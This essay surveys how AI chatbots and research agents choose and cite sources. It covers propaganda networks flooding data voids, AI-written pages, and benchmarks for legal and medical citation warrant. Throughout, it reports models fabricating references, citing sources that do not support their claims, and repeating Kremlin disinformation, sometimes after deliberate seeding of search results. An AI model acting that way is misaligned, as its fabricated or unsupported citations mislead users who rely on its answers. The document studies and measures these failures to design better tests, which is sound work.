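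In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from a Russian fake news network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2%, and were inconclusive in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure a month later. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and not publishing the full set.

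Their results suggest that obscurity explains most of the difference. Ten of the 13 prompts concerned narrow claims, such as details about biological laboratories in Armenia. Of the 320 answers to these prompts, 34 cited Pravda, compared with none of the 96 answers about claims that major media had widely debunked. The researchers attribute the problem more to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, than to deliberate manipulation of AI. But the two explanations are compatible, because someone trying to manipulate AI can fill those voids first by publishing millions of articles.

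The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) reported a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen because mainstream media hadn't covered them. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian foundation under EU sanctions. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without naming their origin, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

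Greene and Shapiro (2026) report a larger, automated audit in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, published in December. They found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested, especially on general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots gave the Kremlin's version, they questioned it more than half the time. An ordinary user is therefore unlikely to see this material, but someone checking a strange rumour is much more likely to.

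Ranking by authority can put a reliable page above a Pravda page, but it does little for the person checking the rumour, because a data void has no reliable page to promote. The system needs a minimum standard for sources so that it can reply that it found no trustworthy one. It also needs to recognise copies, since models tend to favour whatever claim appears most often in the prompt.

Excluding known propaganda sites is simpler. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed such sites, including the Pravda network, from its training data, though this doesn't stop a search tool from retrieving them later. The Global Disinformation Index proposes a continually updated exclusion list for AI systems. It has supplied similar lists to advertising companies, so it has an interest in the idea. A list also helps only if products apply it. The EU publishes the names of the outlets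 it sanctions, yet Reporters Without Borders found chatbots still serving their content in September 2026, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

### AI-generated sources and pages written for AI search

Some pages that appear in AI answers have a commercial rather than political purpose. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) note in *Synthetic Sources?* that companies publish AI-written lists of the "best" products with their own in first place. These lists look like independent reviews, and a system that knows nothing about the publisher may treat them that way.

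Allaham and Diakopoulos submitted 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated, with the highest share on environmental questions. That figure depends on the detector's accuracy, and it does not measure whether the pages are true, since a hospital may use AI to draft an accurate leaflet. The larger concern is that a model may treat several AI-written pages as independent confirmation when they all derive from similar models trained on similar text.

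Readers can also trust a page because of its format, as Wilson noted of dictionaries. An AI-written encyclopedia such as Grokipedia, from Elon Musk's company xAI, benefits from this trust. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) points out that automated systems both write the claims in such an encyclopedia and choose the sources that support them. It proposes measuring the shares of an article's citations that go to academic, governmental, journalistic and other sources. This would expose an article that relies on unusual sources, though a high share of government citations would not have helped with the vaccine page.

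### Specialists and people without standing

Institutions often have standing for reasons unrelated to what they know. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) calls this institutional advantage, and contrasts an open-source project, which earns trust by letting anyone inspect its code, with a monopoly that relies on its market position. An AI system that ranks sources by institution passes this advantage on. Some systems already put small publishers at a disadvantage. PageRank, for example, undervalues local government sites that few other sites link to. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, models ranked named individuals low, so a specialist who publishes on a personal site would start near the bottom. Most of the models did slightly prefer a newspaper from the same place as the person or building in question.

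These preferences are between invented sources, so they don't show how often a real ranking hides a correct answer. Measuring that would require a set of cases in which the outsider turned out to be right, and nobody seems to have built one.

Autism researchers publicly rejected the CDC's new wording on its vaccine page, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, an organisation run by autistic people, called the agency's new statements "lies", according to KFF Health News. A ranking that puts government sources first would place both below the page they were correcting.

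But the CDC also appeals to people whom institutions have ignored. On its page, it notes that about half of the parents of autistic children in surveys believe vaccines played a role, and it complains about neglected studies. Being ignored is therefore not evidence of being right. Parents know best when their child's symptoms appeared, but they are poorly placed to judge the cause. Symptoms often become noticeable in a child's second year, soon after several vaccinations, so the timing would look suspicious to many parents even if vaccines had no effect.

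The case for trusting institutions is partly statistical. If one in twenty web pages that contradict a health agency is right, a system that can't tell which one would be wrong 19 times out of 20 if it sided with them. Institutions also employ people to check their work, and other institutions can correct them when those checks fail, as the pediatricians did here. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, only 52% of Americans are confident in the CDC on vaccine safety, and they are more likely to accept guidance from the American Medical Association than from the CDC. Many have apparently moved their trust to another institution rather than given up on institutions.

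A topic-specific ranking keeps most of this benefit while including more specialists. It would rank an autism researcher above a general practitioner on autism, and a driver who uses the highway every day above the legislature on whether a tree is hiding the speed limit sign. It would also guard against experts who speak outside their field. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether models can spot bias in news, counts the use of such experts as a form of authority bias. That definition also covers credentials that replace evidence instead of accompanying it, so a specialist's page should still rank higher if it gives data.

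### Comparing the remedies

Nobody has tested the main remedies side by side. These ratings are inferences from the cases above:

| Remedy | Altered official page | Network of copied claims | Overlooked specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank sources by topic | Little help, since the CDC is an official body on health | Some help, if a credible source covers the topic | Most help |
| Check that sources are independent | Some help | Most help, since 150 sites count as one | Some help, since copies can't outvote one expert |
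| Date every source's status | Most help | Little help | Little help |
| Show disagreement | Helps if the answer weighs the evidence | Risky | Helps |

Topic-specific ranking would have failed on the vaccine page unless the topics were very narrow. When Seo and colleagues scored types of source, they gave official bodies the top score for medicine, regardless of who runs them. Former CDC officials said that readers can no longer trust what the agency posts on certain subjects, including vaccine safety. A ranking could lower the CDC's score on those subjects and leave its score on food poisoning unchanged.

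Independence matters for the evidence too. The 28 states that follow the pediatricians' schedule mostly rely on one body's judgement, so they aren't 28 separate assessments. The 40 studies carry more weight because different researchers did them in seven countries. Shared funding or data is harder for a system to detect than copied text.

Dating means recording when a source took a position and what changed when it dropped the old one. A system with a saved copy of the CDC's 2024 page could notice that the agency had reversed itself, then look for the research behind the reversal. A rule that prefers the newest official version works for most questions about current law, but here it would have chosen the wrong page. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes similar records for AI systems themselves, with public logs of major updates and of false outputs that a developer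 has withdrawn. It also recommends visual cues that show users how certain information is.

Showing disagreement is the easiest remedy to do badly. Alyukov and colleagues found that when chatbots cited Pravda sites without endorsing the false claim, about a third of the answers presented the sites as part of a landscape of "conflicting reports". This treats a propaganda network as a legitimate party to a dispute, which is what it wants. An answer should report a disagreement only if each side includes at least one independent source with relevant knowledge, or a body whose position the reader is likely to encounter. It should also state each side's evidence. Under this rule, an answer about vaccines and autism should include the CDC's position and explain its weaknesses. If a rumour appears only on copied sites, the answer should say plainly that no reliable source supports it.

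## How to test whether an answer rests on the right authority

To compare remedies for bad rankings fairly, a test must record which source each answer should have relied on. Most existing tests check whether the answer is right, whether the cited page exists, and whether its text matches the sentence that cites it. An answer can pass all these checks while citing a source that doesn't govern the question. A legal framework from 2026 would catch such answers, but its creators have tried it only on 18 answers they wrote themselves. Tests of the sources AI research agents cite have become stricter this year, but few grade authority.

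### What ordinary scores miss

Suppose a driver asks for the speed limit on a highway in her state. The system answers 55 and cites the neighbouring state's traffic code, which happens to set the same limit. The answer is correct and the link works, but that code doesn't apply to her road, and the system would have misled her if the two limits had differed.

AI systems often cite bad sources for good answers. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 did at least as well as senior trainees on a 2024 exam for orthopaedic surgeons, but that a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented. This happened even when the answer was correct and the reasoning sound.

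False claims can also have sources that support them. *DREAM*, a paper mostly by Amazon researchers, used 15 pairs of claims, each with a true claim and a plausible false one, both backed by a supporting citation. As false claims replaced more of the true ones, the citation score from an older benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, stayed flat, while *DREAM*'s own factuality score, which relies on independent searches, fell steadily. The citation score could not have fallen, because every false claim had a supporting citation, so a citation check can't detect this kind of error.

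Some of the tests described earlier also assess the source itself. The Stanford researchers counted a citation as misgrounded if the source didn't apply, Vals AI scored authoritativeness separately from accuracy, and Vykopal and colleagues rated the credibility of sources separately from their support for each claim.

### Claim, authority and context

In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) judge each legal claim together with the authority offered for it and the context of the question, which includes the jurisdiction, court, date, stage of the case and type of user. A claim has warrant if its source exists, supports it, applies in that context, is current on that date, and has the legal standing that the answer gives it. The neighbouring state's code therefore warrants "the limit is 55" for a driver on that state's roads but not for the driver in the example.

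Annotators judge only consequential claims, meaning those that could change what the user does or the risk she takes. "You have 30 days to appeal" is consequential, while "deadlines vary" usually isn't.

Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways in which an answer can fail. The examples here are partly theirs:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The source or quotation doesn't exist | An invented case |
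| Attribution | A real source doesn't support the claim | A case cited for the opposite of its holding |
| Authority status | The answer overstates a source's legal force | A handbook presented as binding law |
| Jurisdiction | The law comes from the wrong place or court | The neighbouring state's speed limit |
| Temporality | The rule is out of date or not yet in force | The old limit of 60 |
| Procedural posture | The answer ignores the stage of the case | A rule for trials applied to an appeal |
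| False-premise compliance | The answer accepts the user's mistake | Explaining why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the same-sex marriage decision, which she joined |
| Epistemic overreach | The answer is confident although authority or facts are missing | A filing deadline given without knowing the state |

These categories are for designing questions and reporting results. For each pairing of claim and source, annotators choose one of seven support labels:

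- Direct: the source states the claim, and the user's case meets its conditions.
- Inferential: the claim follows from the source through, for example, a definition or an exception.
- Partial: the source supports only a narrower claim.
- Contradiction: the source refutes the claim.
- No address: the source covers the topic but not the claim.
- Out of scope: the source doesn't apply, for example because of its place, date or legal standing.
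- Unsettled: valid sources conflict, or none resolves the point.

### An appeal deadline, field by field

In the paper's main example, a user lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The court entered judgment on 1 May 2026, and he asks whether he has 30 days to appeal. The system answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule sets the ordinary deadline, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

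| Field | Entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | He has 30 days to appeal | Consequential |
| Authority | Rule 4(a)(1)(A) | Exists and is on topic |
| Legal standing | Binding federal rule | Correct |
| Date | In force in May 2026 | Current |
| Facts of the case | A federal agency is a party | Rule 4(a)(1)(B) governs instead |
| Support | The rule supports 30 days for ordinary civil appeals | Partial |
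| Warrant | The rule doesn't fit this case | Fail |
| Response | An unqualified yes | Fail |

If he asks on day 40, the mistake could lead him to conclude that he is too late and miss his chance to appeal. The same answer and citation would have been right if he had lost to a private company, and Taranukhin and Shwartz include that version as a separate question. Pairs like this, which differ in one fact, show whether a system took the fact into account or just repeated the usual rule.

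The support label is debatable. The paper uses "partial", but the rule doesn't apply to this user's case, so a careful annotator might well choose "out of scope".

A separate score covers how the system should respond. It can answer, narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, warn, abstain, or correct a false premise, and a good response often combines several of these. Annotators compare the system's combination with the experts' using F1, the balance of precision and recall. Suppose the experts wanted it to answer, narrow and warn, and it only answered. Everything it did was right (a precision of 1), but it did a third of what it should have (a recall of 1/3):

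F1 = 2 × 1 × (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.5

Taranukhin and Shwartz then apply a veto that gives zero to any system that states an unsupported deadline as settled law, so this answer's score drops from 0.5 to 0. An answer that only tells the user to consult a lawyer also fails, because it leaves out the 60-day rule he needs.

They also weight errors by the harm they could do:

weighted error = (total weight of the faulty claims) / (total weight of all claims)

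If the wrong deadline has a weight of 5 and the answer also makes two correct claims with weights of 2 and 1, the weighted error is 5/8, or 63%. Counting the claims equally would give 33%. The paper leaves the actual weights to lawyers and test designers, who should set them before seeing any results.

### What the pilot can't show

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried the labels on six questions. Two were about appeal deadlines, and the others covered the Ginsburg premise, the overruled *Casey* test, a bankruptcy deadline and a landlord who won't repair the heating. For each question, they wrote a default answer with a real source, a broad refusal, and an answer that claimed only what the law supported, for a total of 18 answers and 42 claim-source pairs.

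All 18 answers passed the checks that the source existed and was on topic. According to the labels in the paper's appendix, 13 answers made only warranted claims, and 7 responded appropriately. The difference is the six refusals, which claimed almost nothing but left out information the user needed.

The pilot shows that annotators can apply the labels and that the scores can give conflicting results. It doesn't show how often real systems fail in these ways, because no AI system wrote any of the answers, and the researchers deliberately wrote five of the six default answers to fail. No second annotator labeled the answers independently, so the pilot also doesn't measure how often two lawyers would choose the same labels.

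Taranukhin and Shwartz say their case would be weaker if warrant labels rarely led to a different verdict on real systems than existing citation scores do. They suggest testing this next with 20 to 50 questions and several public systems.

A fuller benchmark would have 250 questions and 1,500 to 3,000 pairings, which they estimate would take 125 to 250 expert hours. That allows about five minutes per pairing, which seems optimistic when the annotator has to check the jurisdiction, date and status of each source.

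### Scoring relevance and credibility together

Authority can also go wrong before the model writes anything, when the system ranks the documents. Lioma, Simonsen and Larsen (2017), in *Evaluation Measures for Relevance and Credibility in Ranked Lists*, proposed five measures that combine relevance and credibility. The easiest to calculate is the normalised weighted cumulative score (NWCS). It takes a weighted average of each document's relevance and credibility grades, and counts documents less the lower they rank:

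WCS = Σ (λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × credibility) / log₂(1 + rank)

*λ* sets how much relevance counts. The NWCS is the result divided by the score for the best possible order of the same documents, so it is at most 1.

Suppose a search for the highway's speed limit returns five documents, with grades from 1 to 4 and *λ* set to 0.5:

| Rank | Document | Relevance | Credibility | Average | Discount | Contribution |
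|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driving school's outdated blog | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | Legislature's traffic code | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.63 | 2.52 |
| 3 | Handbook chapter | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | Forum post | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 5 | Transport department's page | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.39 | 1.35 |

The contributions add up to about 8.5. The best order, with the traffic code first and the transport department second, would give about 9.3, so the NWCS is 0.91. The score is high even though the list has the wrong limit at the top, because even the worst possible order of these documents would score 0.85. The figure therefore means little unless the lowest possible score is reported with it.

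The measure also gives a perfect score of 1 to a list of five equally poor documents, because no other order would be better. *Principled Multi-Aspect Evaluation Measures of Rankings* (Maistro, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) identifies this flaw in existing measures and proposes a method that avoids such anomalies and works for any number of qualities. In tests on 425 sets of results submitted to TREC, the method distinguished between systems better than the existing measures did.

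Lioma and colleagues tested their own measures on a much smaller scale. Ten computer scientists graded the top five Google results for ten queries chosen to attract dubious pages, such as "Vaccines bad for children". The lists averaged 0.93 on a standard relevance measure and 0.48 on a credibility measure, but 0.94 on NWCS. The list for "Brexit illuminati" scored 0 on credibility and 0.985 on NWCS.

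Another of their measures, a weighted harmonic mean, is safer. It combines a separate relevance score *R* with a credibility score *C*:

combined = 1 / (λ/R + (1 − λ)/C)

With the averages of 0.93 and 0.48 and equal weights, this gives 0.63. The result is zero whenever either score is zero. A system can't make up for unreliable sources by finding pages that match the question well.

Authority grades also need to depend on the question. Lioma and colleagues grade credibility without considering the query, so a neighbouring state's traffic code would get the top grade even when the question is about the user's own state.

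### Does the source support the claim?

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built a system called SourceCheckup to check whether cited sources support the statements attached to them. They applied it to seven models' answers to 800 common medical questions, which gave 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers included a statement that the sources didn't fully support, and some sources contradicted the answer. Doctors' independent assessments supported these results.

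GPT-4o with web search did better, but about 30% of its statements were still unsupported, and nearly half of its answers weren't fully supported. The unsupported statements are probably concentrated in certain answers, because if they fell at random, about 83% of answers with five statements would contain at least one. A system that could identify the bad answers would therefore remove a large share of the problem.

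*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. SourceCheckup doesn't measure adequacy, which depends on the study's design, patients and date and on the institution behind it. The case report on a herbal supplement discussed earlier would support a sentence about its ten patients but would still be a poor basis for advice.

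The adequacy of a citation is easier to judge when the question comes from an official guideline. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) turned 70 recommendations from four orthopaedic guidelines into prompts and asked ChatGPT for references. Each question therefore has a known authority that an expert could compare with the model's choices.

### Can an agent catch false legal citations?

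Checking every citation by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether AI agents can do it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026; a different Liu from the Copilot study) introduces a benchmark called LePhantomCite. Of its 1,300 short texts, 1,000 are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI-written errors were unlikely, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are model-written statements of what a case decided, which the researchers checked against Westlaw.

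There are five kinds of error: a case that doesn't exist, a case name that doesn't match its reference number, a wrong page number, an altered quotation, and a misstatement of what the case decided. The agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions. These are results for 390 test texts:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 37% | 58% | 45% |
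| GPT-5 as an agent | 41% | 84% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 76% | 63% | 69% |

Recall is the share of planted errors that a system found, and precision is the share of its warnings that were correct. GPT-5 missed few errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false. Claude Opus 4.8 gave far fewer false warnings but missed over a third of the errors.

Precision would probably be lower in real filings, because errors would be rarer. About a quarter of the benchmark's citations contain an error. If one in 20 did, and Claude made mistakes at the same rates, only about a third of its warnings would be correct.

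GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misstatements, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Official page numbers for many cases are available only through Westlaw and Lexis, so a better model wouldn't necessarily find more of these errors. Missing data also caused false alarms. Of the 132 genuine citations in the test that weren't in CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as errors, while GPT-5, which often looked for the case elsewhere, flagged 25%. A checker without access to paywalled sources can therefore mistake a real authority for an invented one.

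The agents also found more than ten typing errors in the original, human-written briefs. However, none of LePhantomCite's five error types covers a case that has been overruled or that comes from the wrong jurisdiction. An agent could score perfectly and still approve an accurate quotation from *Casey* as current law.

### Grading the sources of research agents

Research agents search many pages and write long reports, so they give evaluators far more citations to check. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models for the consultancy PwC. Software extracted each citation from a report and fetched the page. Then it checked whether the link worked, and language models judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. These are four of the results:

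| Model | Link works | On topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A reader who checks that a few links work and lead to relevant pages has therefore learned little about whether those pages support the claims. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

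The support figures are probably somewhat too low, because the software assigned a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to support. The sample also looks smaller than the 130 questions the paper reports. Every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 questions per model.

Other tests give different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports citation accuracy of 78% to 94% on DeepResearch Bench, and a top score of 65% for citation quality on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 tasks from everyday use of Perplexity. It also estimates that 3% to 13% of the web addresses such systems cite are fabricated. A test that skips pages it can't open will miss these and overstate how reliable the citations are.

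Few benchmarks grade how authoritative a source is. *DREAM* does so by domain, with the drawbacks described earlier. *Dr. Bench* (2025) lists trustworthy sources for each of its 214 tasks, which comes closer to recording the right authority for a question. In *SourceBench*, Jin and colleagues found that GPT-5's sources scored highest for domain authority (4.74 out of 5, against 4.23 for Google) but no higher than Google's for relevance (3.92 against 3.95). An overall average would hide that GPT-5's lead came from its choice of publishers.

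### A test design

A test of authority should measure whether a system finds the governing source, follows it when other sources disagree, and cites it. No existing benchmark does everything such a test needs, but a developer could combine parts of several.

The test should start from a saved copy of every document, with the date on which it was current. Otherwise a source can change during the test and alter the right answer. The CDC's vaccine page, for example, changed in November 2025. The answer key needs a date too. *DREAM* compared reports on 20 fast-changing subjects, written first with current information and then as if the writer knew nothing after January 2025. Its completeness score fell from 79 to 45 out of 100 because its checklist included dated facts, while an older benchmark's score stayed at 50.0 because its checklist had none.

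The questions should put documents of known rank in conflict. For the highway, they might look like this:

| Case | Documents | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Higher source is right | Traffic code (55), outdated blog (60) | 55, citing the code |
| Lower source is right | Traffic code (55), order for a stretch of roadworks (40) | 40 at the roadworks, citing the order |
| Older version is right | Current code (55), previous code (60), driver stopped before the change | 60, citing the previous code |
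| Wrong claim is repeated | Traffic code (55), three copies of the blog (60) | 55, citing the code |
| Nothing governs | Neighbouring state's code only | Report that no governing source was found |

The second and third cases should be as common as the first. If the highest and newest source were always right, a system could get full marks by always choosing it. The order of the documents should also vary. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a finding that research agents favoured evidence they saw early or repeatedly.

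To find out whether the model responds to a source's name or its text, the tester can swap the labels, so that the legislature's name appears above the blog's figure. The tester should also invent the roads, as Schuster and colleagues did with the people in their experiment. If the model chooses a figure 90% of the time under the legislature's label and 30% under the blog's, the label accounts for 60 percentage points. A small effect would mean the model is ignoring who published each document. A large effect is right for a speed limit, but would be worrying for a medical claim where the text describes weak evidence.

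At least two experts should decide independently which source governs each question. Raw agreement between them can mislead if one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose two lawyers agree on 90 of 100 citations, and each accepts 85. They would agree on 74.5% by chance alone (0.85² + 0.15²), so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.61. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend reporting agreement separately for each field, since lawyers will agree more on whether a case exists than on whether it applies. Where the experts still disagree after discussion, the right label may be "unsettled", and the system should get credit for reporting the conflict. A language model can draft the labels, but experts should confirm the high-risk ones,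 because the model may make the same mistakes as the systems it is grading.

The results should keep three scores separate. Retrieval is the share of questions for which the governing source reached the model. Choice is how often the model's answer followed that source once it had it, and citation is how often those answers also cited it for a claim it supports. Multiplying them gives the share of questions on which everything went right:

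| System | Retrieval | Choice | Citation | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 90% | 54% |
| B | 60% | 100% | 90% | 54% |

The two systems tie overall but need different improvements. System A finds the right source but then bases its answer on another, so better handling of conflicts between sources would help it more than better search. System B needs better search. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) similarly scores citations, claims and answers in stages, and an answer must pass the earlier checks to get credit in the later ones.

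A test should count correct answers given without the governing source separately, since the model presumably relied on memory or luck. The citation score should depend only on the page the system cited. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its judge to rule separately on the original citation and on the truth of the claim, so that a better source found later can't make up for a bad citation.

With 100 questions of each type, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a system that fails on a whole category, but not to rank two similar systems. Commercial products that search the live web can't use a saved collection, so the tester has to archive every cited page on the day of the test. The tester can measure how these products choose between conflicting documents only by pasting the documents into the prompt.
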